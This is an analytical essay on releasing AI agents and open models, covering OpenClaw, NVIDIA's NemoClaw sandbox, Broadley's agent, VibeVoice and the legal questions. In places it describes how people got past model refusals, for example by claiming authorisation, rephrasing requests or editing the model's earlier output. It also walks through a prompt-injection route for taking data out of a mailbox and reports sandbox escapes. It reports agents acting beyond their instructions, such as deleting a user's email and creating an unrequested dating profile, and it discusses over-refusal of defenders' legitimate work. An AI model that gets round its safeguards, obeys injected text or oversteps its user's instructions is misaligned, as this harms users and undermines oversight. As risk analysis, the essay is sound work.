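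These percentages are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues used software to identify refusals, and it counted vague answers as well as outright refusals. In a sample of 200 answers, it labelled half as refusals, while human reviewers labelled 35%. The models also date from 2024. Some refusals were reasonable, even though all the requests came from a legitimate competition. In one example, a student asked for a tool that would try default passwords across a network in order to train teammates. An attacker could ask for the same tool and give the same reason.

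The study may understate the problem for log analysis. The models refused none of the students' requests to analyse logs, but the commercial models blocked this task at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's logs were full of live attack code, which the students' requests may not have included. A defender could therefore find a model helpful in every exercise and then lose access to it during a serious attack.

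### What attackers do after a refusal

Refusals may not stop attackers reliably enough to justify this drawback. In 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company Cisco's security research group, examined records that attackers had left behind while using AI tools, mostly logs of their prompts, and concluded that safeguards gave little protection. When a model refused, attackers typically claimed to have permission, described the work as something harmless or tried again in a different form. These simple methods often worked, and some attackers switched to another model instead.

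One attacker had built his agent on OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, and wanted to break into apps that handle cryptocurrency. He spent a long time arguing with a model that refused, then switched to a model stripped of its safeguards, which did the work. In at least one case the agent copied an app's database, with records of more than 1,300 users. The first model's safeguards delayed him only until he switched, as critics of open release would predict.

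Other cases in the Talos records are less one-sided. A man who seemed to understand little about programming got a model to build him a tool for knocking websites offline. By the time his real purpose became clear and the model began to object, he had a basic version. But he couldn't fix its faults himself, so he had to keep persuading a resistant model to help. Some novices who asked models to test a company's systems were told to prove they were authorised. Refusals slowed these people down and may have limited what they could achieve, but someone with more skill would have needed less help.

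Talos found the same pattern among attackers. Beginners could assemble malware that partly worked, but they couldn't improve it, whereas experts built highly effective malware.

The records can't show how well refusals work overall. Talos saw attackers careless enough to leave their logs behind, and the unknown number who gave up after a refusal would have left little to find. Talos also had trouble telling some attackers from legitimate testers, even with whole sessions to read, and a model usually has to decide with much less information.

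Talos and Campbell and colleagues seem to disagree about the effect of claiming authorisation, which helped the attackers Talos described but hurt the students in Campbell and colleagues' study. This may be because most of the attackers probably used newer models. Persistence may also matter, since the study looked at single requests, while the attackers could argue for hours. A defender handling an incident is less likely to have that much time. In both settings, the model had only the user's word as evidence of authorisation. A provider that verified identities in advance could treat attackers and defenders differently, which is the idea behind OpenAI's programme for trusted users.

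### The missing comparison

The DARPA competition provides a partial figure for the benefit to defenders, and the HexStrike reports give a slight indication of how many attackers a release might add. Nobody seems to have measured both effects for the same tool, so the evidence doesn't show whether either release reduced harm overall.

The 45 fixes in the table also can't be compared directly with attacks, because attackers never exploit most flaws. If they would have exploited one in twenty of these flaws (an invented figure), the fixes prevented about two attacks. Those attacks might have been disastrous, since the software is widely used, or they might have been trivial. An attacker who used HexStrike might have succeeded with his old tools a few days later, in which case the release added only the harm he did in those days.

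A useful study would follow one published tool and count both the flaws that defenders other than its developers fixed with it before anyone exploited them and the attacks that would have failed or come later without it. It would also need a comparison group of similar projects whose maintainers received the tool privately, as selected organisations received Mythos. If those projects fixed nearly as many flaws, most of the defensive benefit didn't depend on publishing the tool.

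Maintainers' records would supply much of the first count, because open-source projects usually document their repairs in public. Attacks are harder to count, since criminals rarely say which tools they used. The companies that host models might have the best data, because agents like HexStrike send their requests through these companies. But they would have to work out which requests came from attackers, and their models couldn't do that in Hugging Face's case.

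## General-purpose agents: withholding, releasing and adding safeguards later

The programmer worries about emptied inboxes and thieves, but Thomas Broadley hesitated to publish a small general-purpose agent in 2023 because he thought it might speed up the development of AI agents.

### Repeating the ARC Evals tests

Broadley had written the agent to repeat some tests by ARC Evals (now METR), a team that checks AI models for dangerous abilities. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, asked how close agents were to surviving without human help, which would require them to earn money, buy computing power, install copies of themselves and change their approach when a plan failed. The team built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password on a computer to stealing a student's login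 details by email (the student had agreed to take part). The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The team aimed for about the same performance as agents that were already public, but didn't publish their code and gave no reason.

In *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* (2023), Broadley describes building his own version of the agent and spending two or three hours improving its prompt. It completed five of the 12 tasks and part of a sixth. It failed three, and he didn't try the rest. It completed every task that ARC Evals' agents had completed and also set up a Bitcoin wallet.

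His agent had controls much like the programmer's. He could approve, reject or edit each command before it ran, and he used this to keep the agent inside one folder on his laptop. The refusals trained into GPT-4 gave less protection. When the model wouldn't search for a user's password, he asked it instead for information related to the user's email address, and it completed the task. ARC Evals' staff got around refusals more directly, by editing the model's earlier output. Anyone who runs a harness can do this, because the harness assembles the prompt. When a model wrote that it couldn't complete a task, they changed the sentence to say that it would make a plan, and the model usually continued. They did this ten times in one run of the phishing task.

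### Broadley's reasons

A reader asked for a version of the tests that anyone could download and run. Broadley replied that he was torn. He didn't want to "accidentally advance the frontier of language model agents", and he thought that better harnesses sped up AI capabilities as much as they sped up AI safety work. But his code was simple and used only public techniques. A programmer could easily reproduce it, and so could a non-programmer with ChatGPT's help.

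One commenter answered that equal acceleration wasn't enough, because safety work was behind and had to catch up. Another warned him about the unilateralist's curse. A third thought publishing was better, since many start-ups were already promoting agents and one more would attract little unwanted attention.

One commenter replied that if other people can easily rebuild the agent, publishing it does less good as well as less harm, so the balance stays the same. If publication would do good *B* and harm *H* when nobody could rebuild the agent, and only a share *k* of each depends on this copy, the net effect is *k*(*B* − *H*). A small *k* makes the decision less important but doesn't make publication more attractive.

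That reply assumes that *k* is the same for the good and the harm, which is doubtful here. Researchers comparing results need to use the same agent, or they can't tell whether a better score comes from the model or the harness. Someone who only wants to build a better agent can start from any similar code. Publishing simple code can therefore preserve most of the benefit to researchers while adding little to progress elsewhere.

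Not everyone close to ARC Evals thought that faster progress on agents was bad, and nobody had data that could settle the question. One early supporter of the team argued in 2023 that agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, because they work in steps that people can read and can use weaker models. The supporter also expected companies to invest heavily in agents eventually, so early improvements would leave fewer to be made in a rush later. The same person guessed that each day of progress gained this way would reduce later progress by half a day, but would still have hesitated to speed up agents deliberately.

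The evidence that similar agents were already available was much better. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, had released AutoGPT under an open-source licence on 30 March 2023, months before Broadley's post. A user gave it a goal, and it used GPT-4 to divide the work into smaller tasks and carry them out. It became the top trending project on GitHub. It also got stuck in loops and cost money at every step. Because it needed some technical setup, it was available to people who could handle code but not to most novices. One user told an AutoGPT agent to destroy humanity, and it reportedly researched nuclear weapons and posted rude tweets about people. A reader of the ARC Evals report said that another public agent had taken about 20 minutes to find a company's new employees and work out their email addresses, a task that Broadley's agent had failed.

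He eventually published the agent. He later added a note to his comment saying that it is publicly available as part of METR's task workbench, without explaining what changed his mind. Since AutoGPT was publicly available, withholding the code would probably have delayed very little.

### Publishing the test without the agent

As a compromise, one commenter had suggested that Broadley publish the evaluation (the tasks and scoring method) but keep the agent private. AI companies could then test their own models, and researchers could build further tests or train agents to reject dangerous actions. The commenter thought this would provide most of the benefits without giving anyone a state-of-the-art agent.

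The proposal suits a developer whose agent is much better than the public ones, but Broadley's agent wasn't much better. The proposal also makes low scores harder to interpret. Evaluations of this kind require an agent, and if every company supplies its own, a low score may only mean that the company built a poor harness. Kinniment and colleagues and Broadley both warned that their results didn't set an upper limit on what a model could do, partly because someone might write a better harness for it.

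In March 2024, METR released tasks, software and guidelines for measuring dangerous autonomous abilities. In the guidelines, METR offers baseline agents but says that AI companies should have significantly better ones (METR, 2024). A basic public agent then works as a minimum standard, and a company can keep its best one private. METR also said it would probably not publish every task in full. A reader had pointed out that once a task was public, someone would write up a solution and future models might train on it. METR therefore had a stronger reason to keep parts of the test private than to withhold a simple agent.

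The programmer could similarly publish a made-up mailbox in which some messages contain hidden instructions, along with a script that counts how many messages an email agent wrongly deletes or forwards. Other developers could use this test to find faults in their agents. But her argument for publishing her own agent is that people will switch to it, and publishing only the test would not let them do that.

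Shared tests are still scarce. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of research on the open-source agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, finds that most evaluations use their own handwritten attacks, which makes defences hard to compare. It calls for standard tests and public collections of attacks.

### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. He used the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the software with almost no conditions. The agent runs on the user's own computer, takes orders through messaging apps such as Telegram and can connect to email, calendars and files. By 2 March 2026 it had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks on GitHub. Many GitHub forks are unchanged copies, so the fork count doesn't measure how many people had altered the code or removed anything from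 it.

Security problems appeared within weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular. In January researchers at Cisco tested a "skill", an add-on that teaches the agent a new task, and found that it secretly sent the user's data elsewhere. They said the public collection of skills lacked adequate checks. In February a student, Jack Luo, found that his agent had created a dating profile for him and was screening matches. He had told it to explore its abilities and connect to sites for agents, but had never asked for a profile. In March the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies and banks.

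One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned people who couldn't use a command line that it was "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely". Steinberger sounded more optimistic in March, when NVIDIA announced its safeguards for OpenClaw. TechRadar's *Nvidia throws its weight behind OpenClaw with new reference tool* (2026) quotes him as saying that they were building "the claws and guardrails that let anyone create powerful, secure AI assistants" ("claws" are agents of this kind). He was describing what he hoped the software would become, whereas the maintainer's warning was about the software as it was. Steinberger's statement doesn't explain how he had weighed the risks when he first published the code.

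OpenClaw's resistance to attack depends heavily on the model the user chooses. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) reports that OpenClaw withstood 8 of 47 attack scenarios with one model and 39 with another. When the researchers added a layer that asks a person to approve risky actions, the best result rose to 43. Attempts to break out of the sandbox succeeded more than two-thirds of the time in every configuration. The researchers had not yet tested the approval layer with real people in working conditions, so it could help much less when users approve prompts without reading them.

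OpenClaw has since gained more protections of its own. NVIDIA's *OpenClaw Security Controls Beyond NemoClaw's Scope* lists a scanner that checks skills before installation and blocks those with critical problems, filters for common prompt injections, and more than 50 automated security checks users can run. But when version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026, The Register, a technology news site, pointed out that the sandbox still wasn't on by default and stored passwords weren't encrypted. The new version was also easier to install, so it was likely to reach more people who wouldn't know to change those settings.

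### NVIDIA's sandbox for OpenClaw

NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw with a single command and runs it inside OpenShell, a program that controls what the agent can reach. NemoClaw and OpenShell are both open source. Hundreds of thousands of people had starred OpenClaw on GitHub before NVIDIA released this safeguarded version, so NVIDIA has a much stronger claim than most developers that the capability was available anyway.

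NVIDIA argues that protections inside an agent are unreliable because an agent with full access to a computer has to enforce its own limits. If an attacker takes control of the agent, its protections may fail too. OpenShell therefore enforces its rules from outside the agent, and OpenClaw runs unmodified inside OpenShell. The rules also stay in force when the software shortens the prompt. Such shortening reportedly made Yue's agent lose her instruction to wait.

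Suppose a user runs OpenClaw in NemoClaw and gives it access to her mailbox. A newsletter contains hidden text telling the agent to upload her recent messages to an attacker's website. The model follows the instruction and outputs a command that would send them. Based on NVIDIA's *Network Policies* and *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, the following steps determine whether the messages leave her computer.

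1. **The policy file.** NemoClaw has already loaded a list of the sites the agent may contact. Entries can also specify which programs may contact a site and what they may do there. For example, OpenClaw can read its own documentation site but can't send anything to it. The attacker's site isn't on the list.
2. **The check outside the agent.** The sandbox has no direct route to the internet, so the command's traffic has to go through OpenShell. OpenShell asks the operating system which program is making the connection, because a program could give a false name. It also checks the program file's digital fingerprint, in case someone has replaced the file since the sandbox started.
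3. **The block.** OpenShell finds no matching entry, stops the connection and records the attempt.
4. **The operator's decision.** The user opens a terminal window that shows the site, the port (the numbered channel the connection would use) and the program. She can approve or deny the request.
5. **The result.** If she denies it, the messages stay where they are. If she approves, OpenShell adds the site to the agent's policy and lets the connection through.

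The user has to decide mainly from the site's name, and an attacker can choose a harmless-sounding one. Her approval also lasts longer than she might expect. One NVIDIA page says it covers the session, but the other says it survives restarts and lasts until she destroys the sandbox and creates a new one. A single careless approval could therefore give the attacker a route out of the sandbox for months.

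### What the sandbox leaves open

If the hidden text had contained an instruction to email the messages to a stranger, OpenShell would probably have allowed the email. The agent needs the mail server to do its job, so the user must have put that server on the list. OpenShell can check which program is connecting and what type of request it is making, but not whether the user wanted to send that particular message.

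Outside researchers have demonstrated the same weakness. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* describes two attacks they built that got data out through channels the policy already allowed, without exploiting any flaw in OpenShell. One began with a GitHub repository that the attacker controlled.

NemoClaw might not have helped Yue either. A user can give the agent read-only access to some services. With read-only access to a mailbox, the agent can't empty it, but it also can't clear out newsletters. Once the agent has permission to change the mailbox, OpenShell can't distinguish an old newsletter from a letter the user wanted to keep. Preventing that mistake requires a check inside the agent or the mail service, such as a confirmation before deleting more than 20 messages. NVIDIA leaves defense against prompt injection, control over the agent's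 tools and the scanning of skills to OpenClaw.

The sandbox is better at limiting damage to the rest of the computer. The agent can write to only a few folders, and it never receives the real key to the user's account with a hosted model. OpenShell inserts the key as each request to the model leaves the sandbox, so a hijacked agent can steal only a placeholder.

Users can also loosen these limits. In April 2026, NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* described three levels of network access (Restricted, Balanced and Open). NVIDIA has since added a fourth, Personal, which lets every program in the sandbox contact almost any address through the two standard web ports without approval. At this level, the upload to the attacker's site would not be blocked. NVIDIA recommends Personal only for trusted tasks with trusted prompts and data.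 An email agent can't meet that condition, because strangers write much of what it reads.

The other defaults have become stricter. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Network Policies* let any program in the sandbox contact the messaging service Telegram, and the April defaults included GitHub, but the current basic list includes neither. However, NVIDIA has also made it easier to remove most of the network limits at once.

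None of this stops a thief, who would approve the requests himself. He doesn't need to strip the safeguards from NemoClaw, because he can still get OpenClaw without it.

### Tests and users

The *Decision Coverage Report* (2026), by the little-known evaluator ConstantX, describes an outside test of NemoClaw within days of its launch in March. ConstantX ran 19 attack scenarios six times each, and NemoClaw contained all 114 attempts. But ConstantX saw no sign that NVIDIA's advertised controls were at work. It credited the result to the model's refusals and to silent blocking by the operating system, so the test shows little about what would happen with a model that doesn't refuse.

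ConstantX calculated that the true rate of containment was probably at least 96.7%. That figure treats the 114 runs as independent, although they repeated 19 scenarios. If repeats of a scenario always had the same outcome, the same formula would give a lower limit of about 83%.

In August NVIDIA fixed 18 flaws in NemoClaw and OpenShell. Two were rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, and one of those allowed an escape from the sandbox, according to *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026), a report on the Japanese security news site Security NEXT. A less severe flaw let an agent bypass some network rules on Linux. Enforcing limits from outside the agent is still a sound idea, but people who don't install the fixes have less protection than they think. NVIDIA calls NemoClaw an early preview and tells people not to use it in production.

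Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people use NemoClaw. NVIDIA's software can report which settings people choose, but so far it does this only in NVIDIA's own quality tests. Even NVIDIA may therefore not know how many users have chosen the Personal level.

We also don't know how many NemoClaw users would have run OpenClaw anyway. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the launch that every company needed an OpenClaw strategy, and TechRadar reported hopes that the new safeguards would increase adoption. NVIDIA sells computers that can run these agents, so it benefits from new users as well as from those who switch. Companies that avoided OpenClaw until NemoClaw appeared count as new users in the harm sum. Their accidents could also become more serious than deleted email. Liang (2026) reports in *Nvidia backs OpenClaw, putting robotics potential, agent security in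 focus* that Huang endorsed OpenClaw in October as a foundation for robotics, and a robot that misunderstands an instruction can cause physical harm.

### Comparing the decisions

| Decision | Baseline | Harm feared | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadley publishes his agent after hesitating | AutoGPT and code that others could easily rewrite | Faster progress on agents | Results from nine tasks, but nothing on how publication affects progress |
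| Steinberger publishes OpenClaw | Earlier open-source agents; he doesn't seem to have explained his comparison | Unclear when he published; accidents and attacks on users became the main concern later | The known faults of earlier agents, but no record of OpenClaw in wide use |
| NVIDIA publishes NemoClaw | OpenClaw, already popular and usually run without a sandbox | Accidents and attacks on the user's own agent | Less than two months of reported problems, but no proof that NemoClaw would reduce them |

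Misuse by the agent's own user wasn't the main fear in any of these cases, although Kinniment and colleagues had included phishing in their tests. Broadley's agent was the weakest of the three, but the public discussion before its release was the most careful. He worried that his code would help agents improve faster, which is the hardest effect to measure. A developer can count deleted emails, but nobody can observe how quickly agents would have improved without his code.

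Steinberger's choice had the largest consequences, and it is the hardest to assess because so little of his reasoning is public. Open-source agents such as AutoGPT existed before November 2025, but that doesn't show that people already had one as convenient as OpenClaw, which spread mainly because it was convenient. The appropriate baseline for his decision is what ordinary users could run that month. By March, that baseline included OpenClaw, which made NVIDIA's decision much easier to defend.

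NVIDIA also avoided the problem that held back LibreSSL, a safer encryption library that other programs struggled to work with. People who adopt NemoClaw keep OpenClaw and can still use its skills, though they may have to approve the sites those skills contact. By late October, NemoClaw supported two other agent harnesses, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's NemoClaw Blueprints Support Three AI Agent Harnesses* (2026). A safeguard that runs outside the agent can protect users of many agents, including forks whose developers added no protection.

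But a safeguard released later and separately protects only the people who install it. To use invented numbers, suppose 100,000 people run OpenClaw and one in ten installs NemoClaw. NemoClaw's sandbox then protects 10,000 of them. If OpenClaw had come with an equally good sandbox switched on, and a quarter of users had turned it off, it would have protected 75,000. The people left unprotected are mostly those who never change a setting, and they are also the least likely to hear about NemoClaw. OpenClaw's maintainers could still protect most of them by turning on its own sandbox by default, although some users would complain, as they did when the project last tightened its limits.

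## Control and responsibility after release

OpenClaw's maintainers can still change its default settings, but only people who install the new version get the change. A developer who regrets a whole release has a harder problem, because other people already have copies. Microsoft faced this problem in 2025 with its speech model VibeVoice.

### VibeVoice

On 25 August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS, which turns a script into up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers and could also imitate a real person's voice. Microsoft released it under the MIT licence, the same permissive licence as OpenClaw, and described its safeguards in a model card, the document that accompanies a model. The card still appears on Hugging Face's *VibeVoice*, a page for a copy that someone else uploaded. According to the card, Microsoft put a spoken disclaimer and an inaudible watermark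 into every audio file, and logged requests to look for patterns of abuse. It also limited the model to research and prohibited using it to imitate anyone without their recorded consent.

Microsoft removed the code on 5 September, eleven days after the release. On the project's GitHub page, *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft explains that it had found people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose, but doesn't describe those uses or say whether anyone had removed the disclaimer first.

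Other people had already downloaded the model. The uploader of the Hugging Face copy thanks the person who re-uploaded it earlier, and links to a community version of the code on GitHub. Microsoft owns GitHub, so people could still get the code it had withdrawn from another page on its own site. Microsoft disabled the demo but still links to the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter version, which a newcomer could combine with the community's code. It no longer lists the larger version, which is the one in the Hugging Face copy.

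On 3 December Microsoft released a smaller model, VibeVoice-Realtime, which starts speaking about 300 milliseconds after it receives text. That speed would suit a telephone scam, but Microsoft restricted voice customisation, so users choose from prepared voices and can't simply supply a recording of someone else's voice. Two weeks later the company added voices in nine languages and 11 styles of English.

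This restriction could last longer than a disclaimer if Microsoft left out the component that copies a voice, because someone would then have to rebuild it. But a fraudster can copy a voice with the August model instead, so the restriction would have achieved much more if Microsoft had introduced it before releasing that model.

### What withdrawal can still achieve

When a developer withdraws a model, it stops updating and endorsing it, which matters to a company choosing a voice model. Withdrawal also makes the model harder to find. The copy on Hugging Face showed three downloads in the previous month, and none of the companies that run models for customers through the site offered it. Other copies may be much more popular.

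Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people a day download a voice model and its developer withdraws it after eleven days. The 1,100 people who have already downloaded it keep their copies. If other copies then attract a fifth as many downloads, 7,300 more people will get the model over the following year, compared with 36,500 if it had stayed available. The withdrawal therefore keeps the model from 29,200 people that year. But the 7,300 who still get it cared enough to look for a copy, and they may include most of the fraudsters.

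Withdrawing an agent could increase accidents. If the programmer deleted her email agent's page after a theft, honest users would keep running the last version without further security fixes. New users would find only forks, some without the approval prompt. She had published the agent to give people the choice of a safeguarded version, and deleting the page would take that choice away. She could avoid some of this by removing the installer but still publishing fixes for people who already have the agent.

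Announcing a removal in advance gives people time to make copies. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people after pressure from payment processors. It gave the original uploaders a short notice period before removing the models. Users organised on the chat service Discord to archive the models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found about 5,000 of them. Even a rumour can have this effect. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* reports that technology bloggers have urged people to download open models in case Hugging Face closes after its sale to Nvidia, although Hugging Face's chief executive replied that the site would not close.

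Withdrawals also tend to come late. In an IEEE Spectrum commentary, safety experts welcomed the removal of the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, which was apparently a response to their questions. A report from June of the previous year had already found people using open image models to make child sexual abuse material. Some had trained their own versions on real abuse images, and removing the original model does not remove those versions.

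### Licences and hosting rules

Once copies of a model are in circulation, the remaining controls are the licence and the rules of the sites that host the copies. VibeVoice's licence gave Microsoft little control. Microsoft states in the model card that the release isn't licensed for impersonation without consent, but the attached MIT licence permits use "without restriction", and it isn't obvious which would prevail in a dispute over a cloned voice. The MIT licence also has no clause for revoking permission, so the people who re-uploaded the model were doing what it allowed.

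A licence that forbids particular uses avoids this contradiction and gives a hosting site grounds to act without a lawsuit. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a Hugging Face co-founder justified removing one of the Xi models partly because its political purpose broke the terms of separate software it relied on. The site left up similar models of Joe Biden's voice, so the result still depended on whether someone chose to enforce the terms.

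Code-hosting sites can judge a project by more than its code. Under its synthetic media policy, GitHub considers how a project is configured and marketed, which sites it links to and what support its maintainers give. GitHub could therefore treat two projects with identical code differently if one explains how to retouch holiday photographs and the other explains how to make fake nude images of a classmate.

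Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. On 11 November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in Transformer, an AI news publication, on how the company applies this rule to the thousands of models on its site that have been stripped of their safeguards. In early October, it had removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it as stripped "for offensive cyber". The same uploader, Audnai, still offered another stripped GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting some conditions, and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. Other uploaders' models also remained, including one whose creators claim to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when Transformer asked why it had removed one model marketed for attacks and left others.

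A rule about what a model is "designed" to do is difficult to apply, partly because a model stripped of its refusals may be able to write malicious code without anyone having designed it for that. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a tool that automates the removal of refusals, told Transformer that stripping a model merely turns it into "an answering machine". The rule is easiest to enforce against models openly advertised for attacks, and an uploader can avoid enforcement by choosing a blander name. Enforcing it still has some value, because a novice looking for an attack tool has less idea which model to download if uploaders stop advertising models for that purpose.

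Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, has said the platform has to be permissive towards contributors. According to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*, she worries that repeated break-ins will force open platforms to restrict access. They could, for instance, let only verified members publish models, which would make it harder for independent researchers and hobbyists to take part. Stricter rules might also lead people to publish stripped models elsewhere. Weidmann told NPR, in the report carried by WXXI News, that he was working to keep Heretic available if platforms take stripped models down. He argued that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

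A host has the most control when it also runs the model, which is called hosted inference. It can then screen each request and stop the service at once. Hugging Face's Spaces feature lets visitors use models in a web browser. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that seven of nine leading image tools there would undress a picture of a woman when plainly instructed to. Only 3% of tools, evidently from a larger sample, had any moderation. In *Unmoderated by Design*, AI Forensics, the watchdog that ran the tests, describes a near absence of safeguards. Two days after the findings became public, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited them in a letter to Hugging Face. Moderation would be much easier on Spaces than on a user's own computer, so technical difficulty doesn't explain why so few tools have it.

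Refusing to host a model works best when few people can run it themselves. A good home computer can run the VibeVoice copy, which has about nine billion parameters. The largest open models need equipment that most individuals don't own, so a novice who wants one with its safeguards removed may depend on a company to run it.

### Who is responsible for a fork

Suppose a thief forks the email agent, deletes its approval prompt and searches stolen mailboxes for bank details. Suppose also that another developer publishes the same stripped agent, promising that it will search any mailbox without the owner noticing, and a second thief downloads it. How responsible are the programmer and the second developer for the thefts?

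Both thefts were foreseeable. The programmer has worried about thieves since before she published, and Microsoft's model card listed ransom and social engineering as possible uses of a cloned voice. But foreseeing misuse isn't enough for blame, or the makers of telephones and ordinary email programs would share the blame for most fraud. It makes more sense to treat foreseeability as a reason to take precautions, and to expect more care when the harm is more likely or worse. The duty also grows as the publisher learns more. Microsoft knew in August that people might misuse VibeVoice. By 5 September it knew that they had, so leaving the code up would then have been harder to defend than publishing it in the first place.

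Intention separates the two developers more clearly. If thieves stopped using both tools, the programmer's project would still be as successful as she had hoped, but the second developer would lose the users he had advertised for. Other people can't see intentions, so they have to infer them from the kind of evidence GitHub considers, such as marketing and user support. That evidence can mislead, because "offensive" security also describes the lawful work of testers who attack systems with the owner's permission. HexStrike AI's website promoted authorised testing while people on criminal forums discussed using the tool. A developer can also label a tool made for thieves "for research only".

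The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that another person's free, deliberate and informed act usually breaks the causal link between an earlier act and the harm. By that test, the first thief caused the theft, not the programmer. The test is a much weaker defense for the second developer, because the thief did what the advertisement invited him to do.

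The thief's responsibility doesn't fully excuse even the programmer. If a house-sitter leaves the front door open, the burglar is to blame for the burglary, but the owner can reasonably complain about the house-sitter too. The programmer has a weaker duty to the strangers whose mailboxes the thief searches, because she never promised them anything, while the house-sitter had agreed to look after the house. Her duty depends mostly on how much easier her release made the theft and whether she could reasonably have prevented that.

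Blame is also a poor guide to whether she should publish, because she could be blameless for every theft and still have a good reason to keep the agent private. She can't know which people will steal with her agent, but she can estimate how many will. If 50 thieves would each do 10 units of harm that they couldn't do without it, her release adds 500 units to the harm sum, even if each thief is fully to blame for his own share.

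The person who removes an agent's safeguards and packages it for novices is usually more to blame than the developer who released it. This doesn't reduce the developer's responsibility, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided. If she left out an easy precaution that would have stopped the novices, she is still responsible for leaving it out.

American copyright law makes a similar distinction. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the maker of a video recorder was not liable for customers' illegal copying, because the machine had substantial lawful uses. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), it ruled that distributors of file-sharing software could be liable if they promoted it for infringement. These rulings don't settle who would be liable for a searched mailbox, but they show that courts can treat a general tool differently from one promoted for illegal use without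 banning the technology.

### EU and US law

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as a finished email agent, and for general-purpose models. It exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under its transparency rules. Those rules require the provider of a voice generator to mark its output as artificial in a form that software can detect. An open licence therefore wouldn't excuse a company from watermarking the output of a voice generator like VibeVoice.

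The EU AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from preparing the technical documentation it requires of others, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a model doesn't qualify for this exemption if its licence limits it to research or non-commercial use, or if its provider charges for it. The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models have to assess and reduce serious risks whatever the licence, which would be hard to do properly without considering copies with their safeguards removed.

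Someone who modifies another developer's work can become a provider too.

| Modification | Does the person take on a provider's duties? |
|---|---|
| Retraining a general-purpose model with more than a third of the computing used to train the original | Yes, but only for the modification |
| Turning the email agent into a tool that ranks job applicants | Yes, because recruitment is a high-risk use |
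| Removing the watermark from a voice generator and releasing it under a new name | Probably, including the duty to mark its output |
| Removing a general-purpose model's refusals | Almost certainly not under the Commission's computing test |

The last row follows from the one-third threshold in the Commission's guidelines. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A ten-minute job on a chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second uses 6 × 10¹⁶, less than a hundred-millionth of the threshold. The test measures how much computation went into a change, and removing a model's safeguards takes very little computation for the effect it has. The person who did it could still break other laws, but wouldn't have to produce the documentation or risk assessment that the Act requires from a provider.

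The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The same amendments ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. These bans will apply to open-source systems too, because the open-source exemption doesn't cover prohibited practices.

Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in June 2026 that sharing sexual images of people without their consent is illegal in Britain and the United States, but that neither country had an explicit ban in force on distributing tools to make them. Britain had passed one that had not yet taken effect.

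In the United States, none of the main federal proposals of 2026 appears to prohibit removing a model's safeguards. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). A company cannot shut down a model running on someone else's computer, so applying this requirement to open weights would come close to banning their release. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is much milder. It includes a report on the security of model weights and open-source software, and support for people who maintain critical open-source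 projects.

### The July 2026 letter

The Trump administration had also considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the industry's letter of 24 July to the arrival of Kimi K3, which approached the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies as signatories at the launch, and CBS News later reported more than 70 signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August and described Microsoft as the letter's organiser. NVIDIA, Hugging Face and OpenClaw also signed.

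Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. It argues that closed models are also dangerous because attackers can breach them, they can fail in ways outsiders don't see, and relying on a few of them gives society single points of failure. The signatory companies want lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

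That standard guards against rules based on speculation, but people have to suffer the harm before anyone can demonstrate it. By then, others have copies of the model that nobody can take back. Microsoft discovered how people were misusing VibeVoice only after publishing it. The standard may be tolerable for a voice model, since the damage comes one fraud at a time and banks can adapt, but it would be a poor one for a capability that could kill many people the first time someone misused it.

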